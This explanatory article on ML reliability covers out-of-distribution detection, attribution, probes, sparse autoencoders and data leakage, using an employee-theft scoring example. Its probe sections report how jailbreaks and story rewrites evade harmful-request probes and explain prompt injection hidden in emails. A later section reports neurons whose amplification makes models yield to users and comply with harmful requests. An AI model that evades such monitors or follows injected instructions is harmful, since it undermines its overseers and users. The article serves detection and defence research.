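This is partly because a high density doesn't mean a model will often produce such images. Consider 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable single sequence is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But there are so many sequences with roughly 600 heads that one of them will almost certainly occur, and nobody will ever see 1,000 heads in a row.

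*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to simple images, which vary in fewer ways than complex ones. A model might spread 99.9% of its probability over a thin sheet and the other 0.1% along a thin needle. If both are 0.0001 thick and about 1 unit long in their long directions, the density at the centre of the needle is about ten times that of the sheet, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle. Simple unfamiliar images can lie on such a needle. Kamkari and colleagues therefore combine the density with an estimate of the number of directions in which the model's images can vary near the input. They report that this matches or beats the best detectors built on the same models.

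This explains how a high density can coexist with a negligible probability, but not why house numbers should fall in the high-density region. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier findings that models like Glow mainly capture relations between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of image share. Nalisnick and colleagues had attributed the gap, for a restricted type of model, to the variance of the images and the curvature of the model's density. *Resultant* (2024) mentions image complexity as another explanation, but notes that it doesn't cover datasets of similar complexity, and describes the failure as unresolved.

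Li and colleagues object that even a perfect estimate of the familiar data's density would not be enough to identify foreign inputs. Suppose a feature averages 0 in familiar data and 2 in foreign data, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The familiar density is 0.054 at 2 and 0.004 at −3, so a density check would flag −3 first. But −3 is about 3,000 times as probable under the familiar source as under the foreign one, while 2 is about seven times as probable under the foreign source. The check should instead use the likelihood ratio, which requires some description of the foreign data.

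Several proposed remedies therefore divide the input's density under the model by its density under a second distribution that represents unfamiliar data. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) lists examples, including models of background statistics and a uniform distribution. How well the check works depends on how closely the second distribution resembles the unfamiliar inputs the model actually receives.

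In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) compares each input with stored familiar examples and distorts it more strongly the less it resembles them. On standard benchmarks, familiar inputs then receive higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones, as they should. This happens even when the generative model receives only noise instead of the image, which suggests that much of the useful information comes from the comparison with the stored examples.

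### Designs that guarantee low confidence

Instead of adding a detector, developers can build a classifier whose confidence must fall far from the training data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, combine an ordinary classifier with one density for familiar inputs, d_in, and another for foreign inputs, d_out. With M classes and equal weight on both sources, the confidence in a class becomes

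p = [p_classifier × d_in + (1/M) × d_out] / (d_in + d_out)

The output is close to the classifier's own probability where the familiar density is much higher than the foreign density. If the foreign density is much higher, each of the M classes gets a probability close to 1/M. Both densities are sums of bell-shaped bumps, and the foreign bumps are wider, so they shrink more slowly with distance.

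In one dimension, suppose a familiar bump of width 1 and a foreign bump of width 2 have the same centre. If a classifier returns 0.97 for one of three classes everywhere, the combined confidence is 0.76 at the centre, 0.37 at a distance of 3, and 0.333 at a distance of 5. With hundreds of features, the wider bump is spread so thinly that the combined confidence at the centre stays close to 0.97.

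Meinke and Hein's theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class can have a confidence much above 1/M. A second result limits the confidence everywhere within a given radius of a chosen input. Meinke and Hein used this second result to draw regions around images of random noise in which their ten-class model's confidence could not exceed 0.11. They then searched these regions for the images other detectors would most readily accept. The table shows the AUCs for separating each kind of foreign image from CIFAR-10 photographs. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with different classes.

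| Method | Random noise | Worst noise found | CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a standard network | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.873 |
| Averaged confidence of five networks | 0.966 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.828 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.953 |
| Meinke and Hein's model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.942 |

(Outlier exposure trains a network to return equal probabilities on a large collection of unrelated images.)

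An AUC of zero means that these detectors scored the worst noise images as more familiar than real photographs. Meinke and Hein's model was bound to do well because its own guarantee defined the regions, but the other detectors' failures are real. On CIFAR-100, where the guarantee doesn't apply, outlier exposure did slightly better. The guarantee reduced accuracy only slightly, with a test error on CIFAR-10 of 5.8% compared with 5.6% for the standard network.

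In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) add an extra class for inputs unlike the training data, without modelling densities. They compute its score from the squares of the network's last-layer features. If an input is scaled up by a factor α, the ordinary scores eventually grow in proportion to α, but the extra score grows in proportion to α². Suppose the highest ordinary score is 0.5α and the extra score is 0.01α² − 5. At α = 10 the scores are 5 and −4, and at α = 100 they are 50 and 95. Rashid and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the extra class eventually has the highest score in almost every direction.

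They tested this on noise scaled up by a factor of 10,000. Standard networks passed nearly all of it as familiar (FPR@95 of at least 99.4%), and theirs passed none. On realistic foreign images, their method cut the FPR@95 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 from 51.1% to 6.0%. An ordinary extra class, without the squares or the guarantee, did about as well (5.7%). Both methods trained the extra class on 300,000 random images, which probably explains most of the improvement.

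The theorem describes behavior in the limit and doesn't give the distance at which the extra class takes over. If the backup software multiplies the number of files Keller opens by a thousand, her log may be far enough from the training records for either design to help. Neither guarantee covers a log from another office that looks much like those records.

### When detection can't be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues ask whether any method can learn to detect foreign inputs from familiar data alone (*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, 2024, extending their 2022 conference paper). They call detection learnable if a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error as its training data grow, for every combination of familiar and foreign sources under consideration.

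If the two sources overlap, this is generally impossible. Suppose a log could equally well come from the company or its subsidiary. The best decision depends on how common the subsidiary's logs are. The detector should accept the log if they make up 1% of all logs and reject it if they make up 99%. The training data contain none of the subsidiary's logs, so they can't be used to estimate this proportion.

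Fang and colleagues prove that detection can also be unlearnable when the sources never overlap. Any finite sample leaves gaps, and an input that falls into one might be a familiar kind that the sample missed or something foreign. They also show that detection is learnable under some conditions, such as when only a finite number of inputs is possible and the model is flexible enough. Their theory supports detection for images that differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

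Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed can vary from case to case, with no fixed upper limit. Having no overlap between foreign and familiar inputs is still not enough, but detection becomes learnable if the two are always at least some known distance apart.

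The method accepts an input only if it could not be foreign in any situation consistent with the training data. If foreign inputs are known to lie at least a certain distance from familiar ones, the detector accepts inputs within that distance of a training example and flags the rest. It never accepts a foreign input. At first it also flags many familiar ones, but their share shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The company would have to know the minimum distance in advance, and a thief who imitates ordinary work may produce inputs closer to familiar ones than that.

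### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that confidence measures whether it is unclear which of the model's classes fits an input, while distance measures whether the input's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source than the training data, and more data or a better formula would not fix this mismatch.

A network's confidence can be low for a photograph from the usual source if it shows several objects. A picture of a desk, for example, may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a mug, each a separate class. When Li and colleagues used confidence and similar scores to separate such pictures in ImageNet from foreign ones, the AUC was only about 0.6. Networks also often have high confidence in their labels for foreign images. Across 14 image models, detectors based on class scores had an average FPR@95 of over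 60%.

A detector like this would be of little use to the company. If 50 of 10,000 employee-weeks are foreign and it catches 40% of them, it finds 20. It also flags 5% of the other 9,950, or about 498, so fewer than 4% of its flags are correct.

The usual improvements have their own problems. Models trained on more familiar data disagree less, even on foreign inputs. Li and colleagues found that a related method, which represents uncertainty about a network's last layer, became worse at detecting foreign inputs with more training data. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%. An extra class works when foreign inputs resemble the examples used to train it. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.

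Larger models improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but slowly. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on features from DINOv2, a very large image model, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors don't have labelled examples of both, yet the classifier's AUC still stayed below 0.95.

These results rule out a general test of where an input came from, but a detector can still be useful. If confidence is low because a picture shows three objects, a user has good reason to doubt the prediction even though the picture isn't foreign. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties that the theoretical worst cases lack. The low error rates that Rashid and colleagues report fit that view. Li and colleagues themselves recommend extensive pretraining for anyone who uses such detectors,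 and accept that an extra class can work if its examples represent the foreign inputs the model will receive. The company could collect such examples from its subsidiary, but it couldn't collect examples of a kind of attack that nobody has tried yet.

### What a flag on Keller's log would mean

Even if Keller's log passes all four checks, the model may have scored it using a shortcut. For example, if her log is long because suspects are logged in detail, it would resemble the thieves' logs in the training data. The distance to the theft class would be small, the energy score would be normal, and separately trained models would agree because they had all learned the same artifact. Her log could also pass if it contained a pattern that a colleague had planted throughout the training records.

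If the log fails the check, the company should stop relying on the 0.97, but the failure is only weak evidence of theft. A new kind of attack may also look unfamiliar, so flagged weeks may deserve a closer look. Suppose the check flags 20% of theft weeks and 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the probability of theft from the base rate of 0.1% to 0.4%. The ratio is lower for the subsidiary's staff. It is about 1 if the backup software causes the check to flag 95% of all their weeks, with or without theft.

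The company can find out by running the check on Keller's immediate colleagues. If it flags 38 out of 40, her flag probably reflects the software they share. If it flags only her, the software is a poor explanation, but a new role, a new laptop or a stolen password could each have made her week unusual. These leave different traces, such as a transfer in the staff records, a newly registered device, or logins from an address she has never used.

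## Looking inside the model: explanations, probes and interventions

If Keller's log passes the checks for unfamiliar inputs, the company can still examine how the model arrived at 0.97. Attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the score. A probe tests what someone can read from the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. An intervention changes some of those numbers and measures the effect on the score, which gives the most direct evidence of whether the model uses them.

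### Attribution

Integrated gradients, a common attribution method, compares an input x with a baseline b, such as an average ordinary week. It moves from b to x in a straight line and measures how fast the model's score f changes with each feature along the way:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between b and x

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

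In the simplified model, the log odds of theft are 4 × (after-hours work − 2). Keller's after-hours work is 2.87, so her log odds are 3.48, a probability of 0.97. An average ordinary week has log odds of −8. After-hours work receives an attribution of 4 × 2.87 = 11.48, the whole difference between her week and the average one, while the number of files she opened receives zero, even though it was the strangest thing about her week.

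The attribution depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an average theft week, in which after-hours work is 4, the attribution is 4 × (2.87 − 4) = −4.52. After-hours work now counts against theft, because Keller did less of it than a typical thief.

For images, researchers display attributions as a heat map. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used heat maps to examine the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. The maps highlighted the tag in the corner of the photograph instead of the horse, which suggested that the classifier relied on the tag. The researchers confirmed this by editing pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag, and it labelled a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's picture.

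### Checks on attribution methods

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced trained weights with random numbers and recomputed the maps. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, so they mostly reflected features of the picture, such as its edges.

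Even a complete attribution may not show whether a small change in an input would raise or lower the score. Suppose a model's only input is hours of after-hours work. Its log odds are −3 at zero hours and 3.48 at Keller's 20 hours, so any complete method must attribute 6.48 to the hours. The log odds might rise steadily in one such model, but peak at 15 hours and then fall in another. One hour less would lower Keller's score in the first model and raise it in the second, though the attribution is the same in both. The company could find out which way the score moves by scoring a log with 19 hours.

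Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods that are complete and linear, meaning that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, meet both conditions. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a small increase in a feature would raise the score. The theorem doesn't imply they fail on every model, but it does mean that a user with a precise question should, where possible, answer it by running the model on changed inputs.

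### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Lapuschkin and colleagues could see the tag in the photograph. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for.

They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some versions of the data, they gave one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned this shortcut, they added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the marked class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every signal and class.

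The researchers also tested two kinds of explanation besides attribution. Concept activation measures how strongly a prediction depends on a feature the user has named, such as stripes. Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

The tests covered three situations:

- The user knows the signal and examines images that contain it. Attribution and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blur.
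- The user doesn't know the signal and examines ordinary images. None of the methods reliably distinguished the model with the shortcut from the normal one.
- The user examines marked images, but the model is normal. Attribution methods sometimes suggested a reliance on the mark that didn't exist.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. No type of explanation helped participants detect the shortcut if they had not been warned about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been warned, only concept activation helped, and only for visible signals.

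*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. A company usually has no shortcut-free version of its model to compare against, so even a clear difference between the explanations could be hard to use in practice.

Keller's employer can compute attributions for the extra log entries if it already suspects that detailed logging raised her score. Otherwise, a heat map of a normal-looking log probably won't lead it to suspect this.

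### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on another model's activations. A linear probe computes

probability = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here h is the list of activations. Training on labelled examples fits the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the original model unchanged. If the probe predicts the label well on new examples, the activations contain information correlated with the label. The model may not use this information, and the information may not be what the label's name suggests.

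Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A language model produces a separate list of activations for every token, and the simplest probe scores each list and averages the scores.

The average works badly on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens, each scoring +4, and sits among 99,950 tokens of harmless code, each scoring −1. The average is −0.9975, compared with −1 without the request. Taking the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens gives +4, but a long harmless prompt contains many more groups of ten, so it is more likely to produce a high score by accident.

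The measurements show this trade-off. Kramár and colleagues trained these probes on short prompts and set the thresholds on separate validation data:

| Detector | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | Missed attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
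| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Probe with learned weights in ten-token windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

(A jailbreak is wording meant to get around a model's refusal to help with harmful requests.)

The moving average also raised false alarms on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The probe in the third row avoided most of these problems, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model. Passing only its uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes for this purpose. They remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt, as the last column shows.

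### Do probes detect harm or its usual wording?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for malicious prompts mostly learn superficial patterns. They trained probes on harmless instructions from a dataset called Alpaca and malicious prompts from one other dataset. On held-out prompts from the same two sources, accuracy was at least 98.8%. They then tested the probes on three datasets that had played no part in training. These are four of their 14 combinations of model and training data:

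| Model | Malicious training prompts | Accuracy, same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

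The probe in the second row flagged about 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the malicious HarmBench prompts, so on this test a flag was evidence that a prompt was harmless.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt but keep its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Suspicious words also caused false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to "kill" a Python process.

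A simple program that counted words and short phrases also classified prompts from the training sources with 84% to 100% accuracy. This shows that the datasets are easy to separate, but doesn't prove that the probes used the same words. The rewritten prompts are better evidence on that point.

The activations may still contain information about harm. When the researchers asked three of the language models whether prompts were harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of each dataset correctly. Nothing in the training data favored probes that used this information over probes that used an easier pattern.

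A 2025 experiment by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind supports this reading. They reported that a linear probe on Gemma 2 9B detected harmful requests almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0 on held-out prompts from the training sources and 0.999 on 3,850 unfamiliar examples. They also trained on Alpaca and a single source of harmful prompts, HarmBench, but made the task more varied by adding jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and turning others into harmless tasks that kept the original text, such as counting its words. The unfamiliar examples included AdvBench prompts, two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms for the prompt's key words.

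The two results aren't directly comparable. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on a threshold, which can be wrong for new data even if the ranking is right. The studies also used different models and read the activations at different layers. But Wang and colleagues found similar failures with other layers and other types of classifier, so the training data are the most likely reason for the difference.

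### Changing only the training data

A study of prompt injection tested the role of the data more directly. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. Researchers usually train probes for these attacks on conversations that contain one, using the moments when the agent has just read the injected text as positive examples and the other moments as negative ones.

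Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a classifier could pass the standard test without using any activations. Its only inputs were seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. In applications that also appeared in training, its AUC was 0.96 to 0.98, close to that of real probes.

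They then built matched examples. One was the same moment in the same task without the injection. Another contained a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. A third contained an ordinary instruction for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Kale and Vishwanath added the first two kinds to the training data, along with attacks in plain text, but kept the third for testing. The table gives medians over six models, in applications that appeared in training:

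| Share flagged | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction for a person | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 97% | 96% |

The last two columns use the same type of classifier, so the difference between them comes from the data. Scores on the standard test were near 1.00 for all three probes, so that test would not have revealed any improvement.

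The repair was only partial in new applications. False alarms stayed low, but the improved probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Another shortcut may remain, because the benchmark reuses one attacker account in each application and a probe might detect that account. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who know about the probe and adapt to it.

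Keller's employer could train its model the same way. For each known theft, the employer would look for an honest week from the same department and month, with the same level of logging.

### Sparse autoencoders

Smith and colleagues had set out to test a different tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as the sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

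h ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_M d_M

Each d is a fixed direction that the autoencoder learns, c is a constant, and the numbers a vary with the input. Training penalises the number of non-zero a's, so most directions are inactive for any given input. Researchers look at the texts that activate a direction most strongly and try to name what it represents, such as question marks.

A probe restricted to a few of these features did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, although the team had expected it to do better by ignoring accidental patterns. A probe using the best single feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on held-out prompts from the training sources but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

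The autoencoder did help the team find a fault in their dataset. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked and found that only the harmless prompts included questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, the autoencoder therefore contributed to the linear probe's score of 0.999, even though the probe outperformed it. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods without an autoencoder find such faults similarly well.

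Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to the team's conclusion, arguing that even a perfect dictionary of a model's concepts might not lead to probes that work better on new data. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which is a separate question from whether the dictionary is good. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap still counted against the method, because it suggested that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts, or that "harmful intent" isn't a single concept inside the model.

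Marks sees more promise in removing a shortcut after someone has found it, by switching off the features that represent it. This could work even without labelled examples that separate the shortcut from the real signal. He concedes that simply deleting certain words also worked well on the task he and his colleagues used to demonstrate this.

### Interventions and "hallucination neurons"

An intervention replaces an activation hₖ with αhₖ and leaves the rest of the calculation alone. An α of 0 switches the activation off, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. The intervention's effect is the resulting change in the output.

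Suppose one activation in the company's model tracks the level of logging detail and contributes 4.10 to Keller's log odds of 3.48. Switching it off lowers her log odds to −0.62, a probability of 0.35. The company would then know that her score depended on this activation, but it would still have to check that the activation represents logging detail and not, say, long working days. Unlike editing the log, this test doesn't require a realistic alternative log, but the altered activations may be unlike any that the model normally produces.

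Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, combined a probe with interventions to study hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by language models. They collected true and false answers to trivia questions and measured how much each neuron (a single internal unit) contributed while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a probe to minimise

log loss + λ × Σ|wₖ|

The second term penalises large weights and drives most of them to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-Neurons". In Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, they made up about one neuron in 100,000. A probe using them detected false trivia answers with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, the figures were 69.5% and 52.8%. But on questions about things that don't exist, a probe using Llama-3.1-8B's H-Neurons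 was 43.1% accurate, compared with 50.6% for random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied these neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Amplifying them generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The researchers concluded that the neurons drive a general tendency to comply. The trend had exceptions, which they suspect arose because strong scaling pushed the activations outside their normal range.

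The neurons' ability to predict errors is well supported. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 such neurons. Nine neurons predicted false answers to general trivia with an AUC of 0.811, and eight did so for biomedical questions with an AUC of 0.974. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches, four neurons reached an AUC of only 0.628.

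These neurons predict errors but may not cause them. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and their weights in the probe must add up to 2. The penalty Σ|wₖ| is 2 whether the weights are 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. If the neurons are almost identical, small accidents in the data determine which one the probe keeps. A penalty on squared weights would favor 1 and 1, because 1² + 1² = 2 while 2² + 0² = 4. Whichever weights the probe ends up with, the model itself might use either neuron, both or neither.

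Cavus and colleagues checked for this in several ways:

- Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected.
- When they resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the overlap between any two selections (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either) averaged between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the dataset. Two sets of ten that share seven have an overlap of 0.54.
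- When they penalised squared weights instead, at most a quarter of the original neurons ranked among the most important ones.
- No neuron appeared in the selections for all three sets of questions.

A probe trained on NQ-Open detected false biomedical answers with an AUC of 0.809, even though the neurons selected for the two datasets did not overlap. Information about false answers must therefore be spread over many neurons, and different small samples of them can predict errors.

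Switching off the selected neurons had small effects. It lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2% on general trivia and, in a related medical model, from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions. Cavus and colleagues report that switching off random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce these effects, and they take this as evidence that the selected neurons have a causal role.

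The result is harder to interpret because switching off the neurons lowered accuracy. If they caused false answers, accuracy might be expected to rise. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so accuracy may have fallen because the model guessed less and refused more, which would fit the claim about compliance. The change may instead have damaged the model's general abilities. Cavus and colleagues did not test these and call doing so the most important next step. They also tested only two closely related models.

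### One log, one explanation

Suppose attribution and interventions both indicate that Keller's score of 0.97 came from log entries showing hundreds of files opened after midnight. Backup software, Keller herself or a colleague with her password could have produced those entries. If the entries are the same in each case, the model performs the same calculations, and every method of examining them gives the same result. The explanation therefore shows which entries the model used, but once the company has the log, it adds no evidence about which of these causes produced them (the likelihood ratio between any two is exactly 1).

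A probe for harmful intent likewise returns the same score when a novelist, a security trainer and a criminal type the same prompt. A probe that also uses the earlier conversation may distinguish them, but only if their earlier messages differed.

An explanation can still affect how much weight the score deserves. If the 0.97 depended mainly on the level of logging detail, the company has little reason to rely on it. If it depended on the files opened after midnight, the company can compare those log entries with the backup schedule and ask Keller what she was working on.

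## Audits of published models and forecasts

Keller's employer can retrain its own model and switch off parts of it, but people who read about a model in a journal usually have only the accuracy its makers reported. Auditors check such figures by rerunning the makers' code, looking for flaws in the test data, and testing the model at other sites or on later events.

### Leakage in published research

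*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a 2022 preprint by Kapoor and Narayanan, lists 20 reviews in which researchers checked published models in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields, found leakage in every one, and together found errors in 329 papers. The 2023 journal version lists 22 reviews and 294 papers. Princeton University's online list, with the same title as the preprint, has the latest count, from May 2024, of 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers.

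These totals depend on how strictly someone reads each review. The preprint counted all 62 papers in a review of COVID-19 imaging models, while the online list counts 16. The total of 648 can't be converted into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many papers would have passed the same checks. Where reviewers reported how many papers they examined, the share with errors ranged from 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. The same two researchers suspect that the true total is far higher, as they write in their AI Snake Oil post *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*. Most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, where many errors are hidden.

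Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Keller's employer could commit any of them:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test data | The company measures accuracy on its training records |
| Joint preparation | It fills gaps in all its records at once, before splitting them |
| Joint feature selection | It picks the features that best predict theft in all the records, then splits them |
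| Duplicates | A copy of the same employee-week is in both the training and the test data |
| Illegitimate features | The model can see the "account suspended" field |
| Temporal leakage | The model trains on December and predicts June |
| Dependent records | Different weeks from the same thief are in both the training and the test data |
| Biased test data | The company leaves out cases that its security staff found hard to judge |

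The last row comes from autism research, where a study had excluded borderline cases. These are often the hardest to diagnose, so leaving them out made the model look better than it would be in a clinic. Earlier researchers did not call this leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like the other types, it produces a score that overstates how well the model will do in the situation people care about.

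Whether a feature is legitimate depends on the task. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure. Patients usually take those drugs because a doctor has already diagnosed them, so the feature is no help in predicting high blood pressure in new patients. No statistical test can detect this problem unless the tester knows when each piece of information becomes available.

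### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also reran a group of studies themselves. Political scientists had long used logistic regression to study civil wars, and several recent papers claimed that more complex models predicted them far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that tested such predictions on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four contained leakage, and they were exactly the four that claimed an advantage for complex models. These are the AUCs for three of them, before and after correction:

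| Paper | Best complex model | Best logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Wang (2019) | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |

In the paper by Muchlinski and colleagues, over 95% of the values in the test data were missing, and 70 of the model's 90 features had no test values. The researchers filled the gaps in the training and test data together, using a program that treated the outcome as another column. The program could therefore use whether a country had a civil war that year to estimate its agricultural exports. It filled in typical wartime values for years with a civil war and typical peacetime values for the rest, and the model then recovered the outcomes from those values.

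Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect in a simulation with a single feature, whose values were one standard deviation higher on average for wars. With no values missing, the best possible model would be right 69% of the time. With 95% missing, it would do no better than chance in most cases, and its overall accuracy would fall to about 51%. But when they filled the gaps with the faulty method, the measured accuracy rose as more values went missing.

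The mistake helped complex models more. The program gave peaceful cases values within a narrow range. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can learn that a value in that range means peace. Logistic regression can't, because its predicted probability can only rise or only fall as a feature increases.

The papers by Colaresi and Mahmood and by Wang reused the same filled-in dataset. The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, used proxies for the outcome as model features. According to the preprint, nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want researchers to justify the split, the features and the choice of test data by answering the 21 questions on a "model info sheet", though readers would still need the code to check the answers.

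The corrections remove the evidence that complex models predict wars better than simpler ones, though they don't prove that complex models can't predict wars. The evidence in this field is often thin even without leakage, since wars are rare. One of the other papers tested its model on only 11 outbreaks of war. It reported an AUC of 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

### How much leakage inflates a score

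Mistakes of the same type can differ greatly in their effect. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, took up to 2,047 public datasets and ran the same analysis on each one with and without a deliberate mistake. The average differences in AUC were:

| Mistake | Rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling features and similar preparation using all the data | At most 0.005 |
| Using the test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
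| Choosing among model settings by their test scores | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random starting points | 0.045 |
| Ignoring dates in data that really change over time | 0.023 |

The mistake in the first row mattered least, although it gets the most warnings in textbooks. The gain from choosing a lucky starting point disappeared in datasets with 5,000 or more records. The result in the last row comes from only 14 datasets, and the effect was close to zero in data without real change over time.

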